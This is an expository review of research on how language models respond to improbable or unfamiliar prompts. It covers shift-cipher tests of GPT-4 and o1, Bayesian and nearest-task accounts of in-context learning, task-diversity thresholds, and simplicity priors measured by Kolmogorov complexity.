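*Embers of Autoregression* provides the most extensive tests with text. Its subjects were the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both instruction-tuned and both long superseded. McCoy and colleagues argue that next-word prediction should still shape such models because it takes up most of their training. They predicted three influences on accuracy, even for tasks with exactly one right answer:

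- Models should do better on tasks that are common in internet text, because they have had more practice.
- They should do better when the right answer is a probable piece of text.
- They should sometimes do better when the input is probable, but this effect should be weaker, because it arises only where a task requires knowledge about that particular input.

The second prediction follows from Bayes' rule,

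$$P(\text{answer}\mid\text{prompt})\propto P(\text{prompt}\mid\text{answer})\,P(\text{answer}).$$

An answer's general probability can determine whether a model gives that answer when the model can't match the prompt to a single answer with certainty. If it could, only one answer would be possible and its general probability wouldn't matter. McCoy and colleagues claim only that models' behaviour should resemble the results of this calculation, not that models carry it out.

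Take a shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "code" becomes "pbqr" and "come" becomes "pbzr". Suppose that a model has to decode "Well, if they don't code, so be it", and that "come" is 200 times as probable as "code" in that sentence. If the model's reading of the cipher favours "code" by 1,000 to 1, "code" wins by 5 to 1. If its reading is less certain and favours "code" by only 100 to 1, "come" wins by 2 to 1. (The odds are invented.)

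The sentence is one of their test items. They took ordinary sentences from a news site, replaced one word in each with a similarly spelled but implausible one, and asked the models to decode the result. Both models wrote the plausible sentence more often than the correct one. For example, GPT-4 changed "owl" to "own" in "a bridge of their owl".

For the main tests, the researchers used 100 news sentences and two altered versions of each. The first version replaced some words with unlikely ones but kept the grammar, and the second scrambled the words of the first. For example, "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" in the first version and "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" in the second. They applied eleven tasks to these sentences and other material. The table shows a selection of GPT-4's results.

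| Influence | Task | Accuracy in the common or probable case | Accuracy in the rare or improbable case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency of the task | Decoding a shift of 3, or of 2 | 76% | 2% |
| | Forming acronyms from first letters, or from second letters | 76% | 3% |
| | Sorting words alphabetically, or in reverse | 80% | 32% |
| | Calculating 9/5 x + 32 (Celsius to Fahrenheit), or 7/5 x + 31 | 33% | 0% |
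| Probability of the answer | Decoding a shift of 13 | 51% | 13% |
| | Reversing the order of words | 97% | 53% |
| | Translating Pig Latin into English | 83% | 28% |
| | Forming acronyms that spell common or rare words | 76% | 67% |
| Probability of the input | Encoding with a shift of 13 | 21% | 11% |
| | Giving a public figure's birthday | 99% | 23% |

Input probability had no statistically significant effect on GPT-4's performance in word reversal, Pig Latin or acronyms. It had a large effect for birthdays because nobody can work out a birthday from a name.

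The shift ciphers show the influence of task frequency most clearly. There are 25 possible shifts, and the three most common in one large web collection are 1, 3 and 13. A shift of 1 is the obvious first example, Julius Caesar used 3, and online forums use 13 to hide spoilers. GPT-4 decoded 82% of ordinary sentences with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3 and at least half with a shift of 13. It decoded fewer than 3% with any of the other 22, although a shift of 2 is no harder than a shift of 3 for anyone who follows the procedure. Task frequency doesn't explain why GPT-4 did better on 1 and 3 than on 13, which is by far the most common shift in the collection.

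As a control, the researchers had the models sort numbers in ascending and descending order, which internet text mentions about equally often. GPT-4 scored 82% and 80%. The researchers also checked that both models could spell almost all of 1,000 test words, so tokenization is less likely to explain the failures.

The effect of task frequency is weak evidence for the fallback view, because we would expect the same effect on any account in which practice improves skill. The effect of the answer's probability is stronger evidence. Encoding and decoding with a shift of 13 are the same operation, since two shifts of 13 bring each letter back to where it started. Yet GPT-4 decoded text into ordinary English correctly 51% of the time and encoded ordinary English correctly 21% of the time. That difference is hard to attribute to the difficulty of the operation. Some of the preference for sensible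 sentences could still come from instruction tuning, and running the same tests on a base model would show how much.

### Models that reason step by step

Writing out intermediate steps improves performance on many such tasks, but it did not remove the influence of probability in a study of shift ciphers. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, had models decode the ciphers step by step. One version of the prompt showed that GPT-4 had the core abilities needed to decode them almost perfectly. With ordinary letter-by-letter reasoning, accuracy generally fell as the shift grew, as expected if each extra step can introduce an error. But it rose sharply at a shift of 13, which requires the most steps if a model can count in either direction. Accuracy was also substantially higher when the answer was probable text.

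Training a model to reason reduced the effects further. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested a preview version of o1 in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, a follow-up to *Embers of Autoregression*. OpenAI had trained o1 with reinforcement learning to work through problems before answering. On shift ciphers, its accuracy ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. It scored about equally well on the common and rare tasks in the original paper's pairs. On one rare task, forming acronyms from the second letters of words, its accuracy was 99.9%, compared with 3% for GPT-4.

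However, accuracy can't show which tasks are harder when a model gets almost everything right, so McCoy and colleagues made two of the tasks more difficult. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 did substantially better at alphabetical order than at reverse order. With less probable sentences, it did better at a shift of 13 than at a shift of 12. It also used far more hidden reasoning tokens for second-letter acronyms than for first-letter ones, despite nearly identical accuracy. On three of the five task pairs, though, it used about the same number for both versions.

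The o1 preview dates from September 2024, so these figures don't describe current systems either. McCoy and colleagues claim only that some tasks are harder than others for a language model, not that a model can't do the harder ones. If a newer model solved every item, testing that claim would require harder items.

### Confident answers to unfamiliar prompts

Models often respond to strange prompts with definite, fluent text. If they fell back on token frequencies, their output would be a jumble of "the", "of" and commas. The digits designed to fool a classifier moved its output away from the label frequencies, and some tokens that rarely appeared in training text can prompt bizarre but specific replies.

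When GPT-4 tried to decode messages written with a shift of 10, its output differed from the correct sentence by 68 single-letter edits on average, compared with 3 for a shift of 13, so it had almost no relation to the message. According to McCoy and colleagues, much of it consisted of recognisable sayings. One answer began with Hamlet's "To be or not to be" and another with the quick brown fox. These texts are specific, but they are also extremely common. When the model could get almost no information from the cipher, its answer depended mainly on how probable the text was in general, as Bayes' rule would suggest.

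Fluent output can also give a false impression of confidence. The researchers had the model always write its most probable next token, so a first word with a probability of 5% would appear just as surely as one with 95% if no alternative was more probable. Once the answer contains "To be or not", the context is familiar again and the next words are nearly certain. Distinguishing a fallback from real confidence would require the probabilities of the first few tokens, which accuracy figures don't include.

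Other errors count against the simplest version of this reply. With a shift of 2, GPT-4 turned "This decision was influenced by the political climate" into a sentence about decryption and a programming language. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that the general probability of the answer can't explain this error, since "decryption" is much rarer than "decision". They attribute it to the instructions, which were about ciphers. Even the quotations were partly a response to the prompt, because they were English sentences where a decoded message belonged.

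A better version of the view is that a model falls back on text that is common given whatever it still recognises in the prompt, as in the earlier example of French. That fits the quotations and the sentence about decryption, and it might also fit the noisy photographs if the network still recognised their texture. But until someone specifies which features of a strange prompt a model will recognise, this version can explain almost any output after the fact.

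## The view that models treat a new prompt as the nearest familiar task

A third view is that the model carries out whichever task in its training text the prompt most resembles, even if the user wanted something else. If so, an unfamiliar prompt should produce competent work on the wrong task.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?*, report a simple case in Llama-3-8B, a pretrained open model from Meta. They gave it worked examples of ordinary tasks, such as finding antonyms, but spelled every answer backwards. For "hot", the right answer would be "dloc". The model was more likely to reverse the word in the question, which would give "toh". Wang and colleagues suggest that reversing a given word is a more common task than finding an answer and reversing it. This is plausible, but they didn't count how often either task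 appears in the training text.

### A prior over tasks

The theory behind this view comes from Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), who set it out in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. Because each training document in their setting has a hidden concept, a model has to infer that concept from the text so far to predict the next token well, and a prompt made of worked examples triggers the same inference. If the model matches the training distribution exactly, its output follows

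$$p(\text{output}\mid\text{prompt})=\int p(\text{output}\mid\text{concept},\text{prompt})\;p(\text{concept}\mid\text{prompt})\;d(\text{concept}).$$

The first factor is one concept's prediction. The second is that concept's weight, which by Bayes' rule is proportional to how common the concept was in training multiplied by how probable it makes the prompt. So the model starts with a prior over the tasks in its training data, updates that prior based on the prompt, and outputs a weighted average of the tasks' predictions.

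A list of names and nationalities is unlike ordinary text, because a biography hardly ever goes from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues proved that the right concept still ends up with nearly all the weight, as long as each example provides more evidence about the concept than the odd jumps between examples take away. Their theory therefore covers prompts that are very improbable as strings. But it assumes that the training data contains the prompt's concept, and they leave other cases to future work. It also assumes that the model fits the training distribution perfectly, and Reizinger and colleagues showed that a tiny deviation can remove the model's ability to infer the concept from the prompt.

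To test the theory, Xie and colleagues trained small models on about 10 million tokens of artificial text with five concepts. Given 64 examples in the prompt, a four-layer transformer answered 60% of questions correctly in one version of the test, and a 16-layer transformer answered 85%. In-context learning failed when the prompts came from five concepts that were not in the training data. The theory would predict this failure, but a low score doesn't show that the models treated each prompt as the nearest familiar task, because models that guessed would also fail.

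### When no learned task fits

Coins show what Bayes' rule does in this situation. Suppose that a predictor has learned about only two coins, one that lands heads with probability 0.2 and one with probability 0.6, and that it considers them equally likely at first. It now sees ten tosses of a different coin, which lands heads with probability 0.9, and nine of them are heads. The odds in favour of the 0.6 coin are

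$$\left(\frac{0.6}{0.2}\right)^{9}\times\frac{0.4}{0.8}=19{,}683\times 0.5\approx 9{,}800.$$

The predictor therefore gives heads a probability of almost exactly 0.6 on the next toss. More data will not correct this, because each further toss multiplies the odds by about 2.5 on average, making the predictor more certain of a coin that isn't the one being tossed. Bayes' rule compares the two coins only with each other, so the odds don't reflect that both fit the data badly.

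The example also gives "nearest" an exact meaning, because in the long run the weight goes to the task with the smallest KL divergence from the real source. For the 0.9 coin, the divergence is 0.23 nats per toss from the 0.6 coin and 1.15 from the 0.2 coin. A coin that lands heads with probability 0.4 is halfway between the two in probability, but its divergence is 0.081 from the 0.6 coin and 0.105 from the 0.2 coin, so after enough tosses the predicted probability of heads will approach 0.6.

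A predictor that began by treating every possible bias as equally likely would behave very differently. After $h$ heads in $n$ tosses, it gives the next head a probability of

$$\frac{h+1}{n+2},$$

which is 10/12, or about 0.83, in this case. Both predictors follow Bayes' rule. They differ in whether the prior covers only the coins from training or all coins, and a trained model could resemble either.

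A model might also resemble neither. A Bayesian predictor's current forecast must equal the average of the forecasts it might make after the next toss, weighted by their probabilities. With two coins, the first forecast is 0.4. It rises to 0.5 after a head and falls to 0.33 after a tail, and $0.4\times0.5+0.6\times0.33\approx0.4$. Statisticians call this the martingale property, and they can test it without knowing which tasks a model has learned. *AutoElicit* (2024) describes a study that found that large language models violate it and argued that their in-context learning is therefore not Bayesian. This counts against the exact formula, but the looser claim that models carry out the most similar task they know could still be right.

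### Transformers trained on functions

Controlling which tasks a model has learned is much easier if the tasks are mathematical functions. In *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023) trained a transformer with 9.5 million weights on sequences that each listed input-output pairs from a single function. The model learned to predict each output from the pairs before it.

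One model learned two families of linear functions, those that use all 20 input numbers and those that use only two. It did almost as well on each family as a model trained on that family alone. When the researchers tested it on functions that use about four of the inputs, its predictions fell between those of the two specialised models, as they would if it were averaging the two.

The researchers also trained a model on straight lines and waves. It continued either one well, but not a weighted sum of the two. Its predictions for the sum were reasonable when the line or the wave dominated, but when both contributed substantially, they were erratic and had no clear basis in the examples. A model trained only on lines did better in one respect, since it roughly followed the line of best fit.

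The nearest-task view predicts the line of best fit but not the erratic behaviour. A Bayesian predictor should settle on the least bad of its options, as it does with the coins. The erratic behaviour may arise partly because the training data contained no random error. No single line or wave passes through every point of a mixed curve, so every function the model had learned gives the prompt a probability of zero. Bayes' rule then yields 0/0, the same undefined result as for "abaa". But Yadlowsky and colleagues report similar findings with noise added, so this is probably not the whole explanation.

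They also varied how rare a task was. Their waves had an average frequency of 1, and only about 100 of a billion training sequences had a frequency below 0.01 or above 5. The model handled fairly rare frequencies but failed on these extreme ones.

Wang and colleagues trained three transformers, one each on linear functions, quadratic functions and small neural networks, and tested each on the other two families. Given enough examples, a model's error came close to that of a function from its own training family fitted to the same examples. The model trained on linear functions even showed the jump in error that linear regression is known to show when the number of examples equals the number of input variables. These error patterns are better evidence for the view than a low score, because they show which familiar task the model was performing.

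A fourth model learned all three families. On four kinds of function that were new to it, including cubes and square roots, it did about as well as the best of the three specialised models.

Wang and colleagues also analysed how a model would choose between two regression tasks, α and β. Building on earlier work by Lin and Lee (2024), they write the ratio of the tasks' weights after the prompt as

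$$\frac{\tilde\pi_\alpha}{\tilde\pi_\beta}=\frac{\pi_\alpha}{\pi_\beta}\exp\left(\Psi_\mu+\Psi_w\right),$$

where $\pi_\alpha$ and $\pi_\beta$ are the weights before it. The term $\Psi_\mu$ favours the task whose training inputs look more like the inputs in the prompt, and $\Psi_w$ favours the task whose rule better predicts the outputs. A prompt can therefore be near one task in its wording and near another in its logic. The claim about $\Psi_w$ is plausible, since Bayes' rule rewards accurate predictions. As printed, though, one assumption of the proof can hold only for inputs with a single coordinate, so the numerical checks are better support than the theorem.

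### Word tasks and step-by-step reasoning

There is less evidence from real language models. Wang and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B a task that its training text almost certainly never contained. A random formula assigned each word to one of ten label words, based on the model's internal numerical representation of the word. Accuracy stayed close to the 10% expected from guessing. The model did far better when the prompt kept repeating the same ten word-label pairs, so that it could copy the answer.

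Wang and colleagues conclude that Llama failed because the task was new, since a small transformer trained on a similar task learned it well. But the small transformer's task was easier, with only 20 numbers representing each word. Llama represents each word with 4,096 numbers, and it had to find a formula that used 30 of them without being told which ones. Its failure to find such a rule is weak evidence about how models handle new tasks that a person would consider reasonable.

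Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, studied models that write out intermediate steps. For the main tests, they trained models from scratch on short strings of letters, so they knew exactly what the training data contained. One operation, rotation (R), moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other, shifting (S), moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. Each task applied two operations in a row, and the model had to write the intermediate string before the answer.

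All of the models' responses were fully correct on pairs of operations from the training data, but at most 0.01% were fully correct on new pairs. The separate scores for the intermediate string and the answer are more informative.

| Pairs in training | Pair in the test | Intermediate string correct | Answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR, RS, SR | SS | 100% | 0.01% |
| RS, SR, SS | RR | 100% | 0.01% |
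| RS | SR | 0% | 100% |
| SR | RS | 0% | 100% |

In the third row, the correct response to APPLE is PPLEA, then CCYRN. A model that performs the familiar pair RS writes NCCYR, then CCYRN. The final answer is correct because the order of the two operations doesn't affect the result, but the intermediate string is wrong. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the models fall back on the most similar task from training and that their apparent reasoning is a "mirage".

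The scores fit the first conclusion well, but the second is too strong. In the first row, every training task that began with a shift continued with a rotation, so a model could ignore the second instruction after a shift and still fit the training data perfectly. The same is true of the second row, with the operations swapped. In the last two rows, the training data contained only one task, so the models could fit it without using the instructions. Someone who had seen only these examples might make the same mistake. When Zhao and colleagues added a small share of the missing pairs, about 0.015%, to the training data, the models quickly learned them. This suggests that ambiguous data caused much of the failure.

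Zhao and colleagues also prove a bound on the error under new conditions. If $\hat R$ is the average loss on $n$ training examples, $B$ is the largest possible loss and $\Delta$ is the total variation distance between training and test data (0 if they have the same distribution, 1 if they never overlap), then with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$R_{\text{test}}\le\hat R+2B\Delta+B\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

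For prompts that the training distribution can't produce, $\Delta$ is 1 and the right-hand side is at least $2B$. No loss can exceed $B$, so the bound holds however well or badly a model performs, and it can't explain why the models failed.

### Training on enough different tasks

Training on only two operations is very narrow. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) varied the number of training tasks and found that a transformer trained on enough of them can solve tasks that were not in its training data.

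Each of their tasks was a list of eight weights $w$, and each output was the weighted sum of eight input numbers plus some noise. They drew a fixed set of $M$ such tasks at random and trained a transformer on examples from that set. Then they compared it with two ideal predictors, which correspond to the two ways of predicting the coin. The first knows only the $M$ training tasks and averages them:

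$$\hat w=\sum_{i=1}^{M}\pi_i\,w_i,\qquad \pi_i\propto\exp\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j\left(y_j-w_i\cdot x_j\right)^2\right),$$

where the $x_j$ and $y_j$ are the inputs and outputs in the prompt and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. The second is ridge regression, which fits the weights directly to the examples while pulling them towards zero. It is the best possible predictor when new tasks can have any weights, drawn from the same normal distribution as the training tasks.

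With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the first predictor and did poorly on new tasks. With more tasks, it moved towards ridge regression. Below a threshold between about 16,000 and 33,000 tasks, more examples of each task made the transformer more specialised in the training tasks. Above it, more examples brought the transformer closer to ridge regression, although the first predictor would have had a lower training loss.

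Raventós and colleagues tested whether a blurred memory of the training tasks could explain this. They replaced each task in the first predictor with a cloud of similar tasks and chose the cloud's width to give the best results on new tasks, but the transformer still did better. The threshold roughly doubled each time the number of weights in the problem doubled, whereas the number of tasks needed to cover all the possibilities grows exponentially. A penalty on large network weights lowered the threshold, and a smaller transformer had a lower threshold than a larger one.

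Wang and colleagues' results are compatible with this finding, although they say the results refute it. Raventós and colleagues showed that a model can generalize from some linear functions to all linear functions of the same kind. Wang and colleagues tested whether it also generalizes to other families. They trained transformers on up to 1,000,000 linear functions, far beyond the threshold, and saw no improvement on quadratic functions or neural networks.

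*When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) examines models whose training tasks come from only one part of the range of possible tasks. It points out that training on many similar tasks could make a model more specialised, so that it handles new tasks only if they come from that part. If so, the number of training tasks matters less than how widely they are spread.

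### How long the ability lasts

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, propose an explanation for the threshold. They treat a transformer's output as a mixture of two predictors, a memorizing one limited to the training tasks and a generalizing one that covers every task of the same kind. In one of their three test settings, a general form of the coin example, the model is given a series of balls drawn from an urn and has to predict the type of the next ball.

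In their model, the log-odds of the memorizing predictor against the generalizing one are

$$\eta=\gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L(D)-\Delta K(D),$$

where $N$ is the amount of training and $D$ is the number of training tasks. $\Delta L$ is how much lower the memorizing predictor's loss is on the training tasks, $\Delta K$ measures how much more complex it is, and $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ are constants. Early in training the complexity term dominates, so the transformer generalizes. As training continues, the advantage in loss accumulates and memorization can take over. Having more tasks makes memorization more complex and reduces its advantage, which delays the change.

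The formula predicted the transformers' outputs very accurately with only three fitted constants for each setting. In linear regression, it explained 97% of the variation on average. But most of this evidence concerns prompts from the training tasks, and Wurgaft and colleagues call new tasks an important next step. They also found that wider networks memorize more readily.

Wurgaft and colleagues disagree with Raventós and colleagues about the effect of very long training. Raventós and colleagues trained small transformers for up to 2 million steps and found that, above the threshold, the models only got closer to ridge regression. Wurgaft and colleagues observed a slow drift towards memorization even with many tasks. If Wurgaft and colleagues are right, some models may eventually lose the ability to handle new tasks, though this could take so long that it never happens in practice.

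### Whether the best familiar task sets a limit

The nearest-task view makes a testable claim, that a model's performance on a new task is limited by the best task it has already learned. For a Bayesian mixture of learned tasks, log-loss makes this limit exact. If task $i$ has prior weight $\pi_i$ and gives a sequence $x$ the probability $p_i(x)$, the mixture's loss satisfies

$$\min_i\left[-\log p_i(x)\right]\;\le\;-\log\sum_i\pi_i\,p_i(x)\;\le\;\min_i\left[-\log p_i(x)+\log\frac{1}{\pi_i}\right].$$

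The left-hand inequality holds because an average can't exceed the largest of the numbers averaged. On the ten tosses in the coin example, the loss is 5.51 nats for the 0.6 coin, 6.21 for the two-coin predictor, and 4.70 for the predictor that allows for every bias. So if a model has learned only the two coins and its loss is below 5.51, it must be doing something other than averaging them.

The limit is less strict with squared error, because the average of two wrong predictions can be better than either. The fair comparison is therefore with the mixture itself, which Raventós and colleagues used. Above the threshold, their transformers clearly beat the mixture of training tasks. This rules out the simplest form of the view, in which the familiar tasks are the particular ones in the training data.

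The limit appears to hold if a whole family counts as one task. Wang and colleagues cite a theorem by Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023) about a simplified one-layer transformer trained on linear functions. On any new task, this model's error equals that of the best linear predictor plus a term that depends on the prompt. The larger transformers in Wang and colleagues' experiments behaved in much the same way.

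Nobody has a list of the task families in the web text used to train a base model. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (2024) distinguishes learning a new task from recovering one seen in training, but telling them apart requires knowing what the training text contained. Wang and colleagues argue that when a language model succeeds at an apparently new task, its training data may have included similar ones. That may often be true, but the same explanation could be given for any success. To test on text whether a model is limited to familiar tasks, researchers would have to choose those tasks before training, keep anything similar to the new task out of the corpus, and compare the model's loss on the new task with the loss from applying the best familiar one.

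## The view that models extend the simplest rule that fits

Wurgaft and colleagues attribute a transformer's success on new regression tasks partly to a complexity penalty, which favours one general method over thousands of memorized tasks. The fourth view extends this idea to every unfamiliar prompt. It holds that many rules fit the training data equally well, and that the model continues the prompt according to the simplest of them.

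### Measuring simplicity by program length

The standard formal measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program, in a fixed programming language, that outputs a given string (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023, *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*). The Python program `print("ab"*1000000)` has 19 characters and outputs two million letters, so that output has very low complexity. If someone chose two million a's and b's by tossing a coin, the shortest program that outputs them would almost certainly have to contain the whole list in some form.

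Most strings are like the coin tosses. There are fewer than $2^{m+1}$ programs of at most $m$ bits, and each outputs at most one string. So the share of $n$-bit strings with complexity $n-k$ or less is at most $2^{1-k}$. For $k=20$, that is fewer than one in 500,000. No algorithm can calculate the complexity of every string, so experimenters use a substitute, such as the string's size after compression.

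A predictor has a complexity too, the length of the shortest program that computes its probabilities. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff used program length to define a prior over predictors. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, describe the result as a Bayesian mixture of every predictor that someone could write in a chosen programming language:

$$S(x)=\sum_q 2^{-K(q)}\,q(x),$$

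where $K(q)$ is the complexity of predictor $q$ in bits. Each extra bit of program halves a predictor's weight. The limit on the loss of a mixture of learned tasks applies here as well, and gives

$$-\log_2 S(x)\le-\log_2 q(x)+K(q).$$

If a 100-bit program predicts a text well, Solomonoff's mixture loses at most 100 bits more than that program over the whole text, however long it is. The mixture is uncomputable, but theorists use it as an ideal.

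### Why more training data doesn't remove the prior

Suppose that predictors A and B have complexities of 100 and 110 bits. After training data $D$, the odds between them are

$$\frac{P(A\mid D)}{P(B\mid D)}=\frac{2^{-100}}{2^{-110}}\times\frac{p_A(D)}{p_B(D)}=1{,}024\times\frac{p_A(D)}{p_B(D)}.$$

If B predicts the training text better by a thousandth of a bit per token, 10,000 tokens cancel A's advantage. With trillions of tokens, the prior makes no practical difference. But if A and B disagree only on prompts that the training distribution can't produce, they give every training document the same probability. The last factor is then 1, and the odds stay at 1,024 to 1 no matter how much training data there is.

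The balancing and stopping models of $a^nb^n$ are a pair of this kind. If the balancing model took 100 bits to describe and the stopping model 110 (invented numbers), a predictor that considered only these two would assign a probability of 1,024/1,025, or 99.9%, to b as the next letter after "abaa". A prior based on simplicity can strongly favor one continuation even when the training loss doesn't distinguish between the models.

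### A theory of how to complete impossible prompts

Mészáros and colleagues turned this into a theory of what an ideal predictor should do. In their story, Bob has a language model that writes the training documents. Charlie alters one of the model's texts until it is one the model could never have produced. Alice has seen the training documents and must predict how Bob's model will continue Charlie's text.

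Alice considers every computable predictor $p_i$ and weights it by its simplicity and its fit to the training documents $D$. For a prompt $c$ and next token $x$, her prediction is, up to normalization,

$$p(x\mid c,D)\;\propto\;\sum_i 2^{-K(p_i)}\;p_i(D)\;p_i(x\mid c).$$

Each $p_i$ is a list of conditional distributions, one for every prompt. The balancing and stopping models have the same distribution over whole documents and differ only in how they respond to impossible prompts, so a distribution over documents would not distinguish them.

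The weights don't depend on the prompt, which makes sense in the story because Charlie's tampering isn't evidence about Bob's model. In ordinary Solomonoff prediction, the training data and the prompt form one sequence, and the predictor updates its weights on all of it. Both models of $a^nb^n$ give "abaa" a probability of zero, so seeing it would rule them both out. The remaining hypotheses would be ones such as "documents follow the rule, but someone occasionally scrambles one", and they might continue the prompt quite differently.

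Separating the two suits language models, whose weights stay fixed while they read a prompt. It still allows in-context learning, because an individual $p_i$ can infer a task from the examples in its prompt. But as Mészáros and colleagues point out, their predictor's response to an impossible prompt then depends on the prior even with unlimited training data, whereas Solomonoff's predictor converges to the true distribution whatever positive weights it starts with.

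To look for a similar preference in a real network, Mészáros and colleagues trained a transformer on strings of the form $a^nb^n$ and tracked the probability it gave to every string of eight letters. Partway through training, the model gave higher probability to strings in which all the a's come before the b's. It only later concentrated probability on those that also have equal numbers of a's and b's. They argue that the model learned the order rule first because it is simpler.

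Another possible explanation is that learning the order rule reduces the loss faster because it excludes more strings. Of the 256 eight-letter strings of a's and b's, 9 obey the order rule and 70 have equal numbers of each letter. Learning a simple rule early also doesn't show that a model will prefer it at the end of training, when several complete rules fit equally well.

### Evidence that networks favour simple functions

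Goldblum and colleagues tested GPT-3 on number sequences generated by short formulas that combined the number 2 and the position $i$ by addition, multiplication and integer division. For example, $(2+i)\times i$ gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. They measured a sequence's complexity by the length of the shortest formula that produces it. The probability that GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell roughly exponentially as complexity increased, much as in Solomonoff's prior. Larger versions of the model assigned more probability to simple sequences than smaller ones did.

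This could result from exposure, because lists of even numbers and squares are common on the web. But the researchers also tested GPT-2 models with random weights, which had not been trained on any text. They had the models generate ten-symbol strings from two tokens, and defined a string's complexity as the length of the shortest unit that produces it by repetition, so a constant string has complexity 1 and an alternating one has complexity 2. The untrained models produced low-complexity strings exponentially more often than high-complexity ones, and pretrained GPT-2 models showed an even stronger preference.

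So some preference for simple output exists before training. However, repeating a token is an especially easy way to produce simple output. A random network whose output barely depends on its input would also produce constant strings, but that wouldn't mean it could find the simplest rule behind a set of examples.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues provide better evidence about rules in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025). Their networks took seven bits as input and output one. There are 128 possible inputs, so there are $2^{128}$, or about $3\times10^{38}$, possible functions. They trained each network on 64 inputs and tested it on the other 64. Since $2^{64}$ functions fit the training data perfectly, a learner that picked one of them at random would do no better than chance on the test inputs. The test inputs contributed nothing to the training loss, which makes this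 experiment more relevant to "abaa" than most tests of generalization.

To measure the networks' bias before training, the researchers drew random weights 100 million times and recorded which function each draw produced. They estimated a function's complexity $K$ by compressing the list of its 128 outputs. The probability of a function fell approximately as $2^{-K}$, the same rate as in Solomonoff's prior.

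The rate at which probability falls with complexity matters because the number of functions with a complexity of $K$ bits grows as $2^K$. There are about $2^{20}$ functions with a complexity of 20 bits and about $2^{60}$ with a complexity of 60. If each function has probability proportional to $2^{-K}$, the two groups are equally likely. If the probability fell only as $2^{-K/2}$, the 60-bit group would be about a million times as likely as the 20-bit group ($2^{30}$ against $2^{10}$). Each 20-bit function would still be more likely than each 60-bit function.

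Mingard and colleagues weakened the bias toward simple functions in some networks by starting them with larger random weights. The simplest functions were still about $10^{25}$ times as likely as the average function, but this wasn't enough to offset the number of complex functions. After training, these networks did much worse than the more strongly biased ones when the true function was simple. Both kinds of network did poorly when the true function was very complex.

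Mingard, Rees and colleagues reported a similar pattern in networks that classify handwritten digits and small photographs in an earlier version of the work, *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023). They added that simplicity is probably one of many biases, and that models such as GPT-4 likely benefit from others. None of the networks in these experiments predicted text.

A preference for simple rules can also lead a model to the wrong rule. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that a simple solution to a hard problem probably relies on a superficial feature of the training data and will fail when conditions change. If models do extend the simplest rule that fits, their responses to unfamiliar prompts should reveal mistaken shortcuts as well as useful general rules.

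### Finding a rule within the prompt

A predictor weighted towards simple rules should change its output abruptly as evidence accumulates. Suppose the input is "011011011…" and there are two hypotheses, that the symbols are coin tosses and that "011" repeats forever. If the second takes 20 more bits to describe, the initial odds against it are about a million to one. Each symbol that fits the pattern doubles the odds in its favor, because a coin would have produced that symbol only half the time. After 20 symbols the hypotheses are equally likely, and after 30 the odds favor the repeating pattern by 1,024 to 1.

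Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences*, found that models of the GPT-3.5 generation switched sharply from producing seemingly random symbols to exact repetition as the prompt grew longer.

Language models do worse when the rule is less obvious. *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning* (2025) tested them on artificial languages generated by random finite automata, simple machines that move between a fixed set of states as they read symbols. The models had to complete a sequence after seeing examples. A brute-force method solved nearly every problem, so the examples almost always contained enough information. Yet simple n-gram methods, which use only the last few symbols, tended to outperform the language models, including GPT-5.

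Most of the well-known models in that comparison were instruction-tuned, so the result may not carry over to base models. The result still counts against the strongest version of the view, that a language model reliably finds the simplest rule consistent with its prompt. A rule that can be written as a short program may be hard for a transformer to infer.

### Images, sound and arbitrary symbols

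If language models can extend simple patterns in general, they should be able to predict data that isn't text. Delétang and colleagues tested this through compression. Arithmetic coding turns any predictor into a compressor, and the size of the compressed file in bits almost exactly equals the predictor's total log-loss. A compressed size of 100% therefore means the model predicted no better than a uniform guess over all byte values.

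The researchers cut greyscale images into patches of 32 by 64 pixels and speech recordings into clips of about 64 milliseconds. Each patch or clip was 2,048 bytes long. They halved each byte's value so that it corresponded to one of 128 standard text characters, and stored the lost bit separately. The model therefore received a long string of seemingly meaningless characters.

The main model was Chinchilla, which Google DeepMind had trained on web pages, books and code. The table gives compressed size as a percentage of the original, without counting the size of the model.

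| Compressor | Images | Speech | Random bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| gzip (general-purpose) | 70.7% | 36.4% | 100.0% |
| PNG (designed for images) | 58.5% | 32.2% | 100.0% |
| FLAC (designed for audio) | 61.9% | 30.9% | 107.8% |
| Chinchilla, 1 billion weights | 62.2% | 24.9% | 108.8% |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion weights | 48.0% | 21.0% | 100.8% |
| Transformer trained on Wikipedia, 3.2 million weights | 215.8% | 228.2% | 224.0% |

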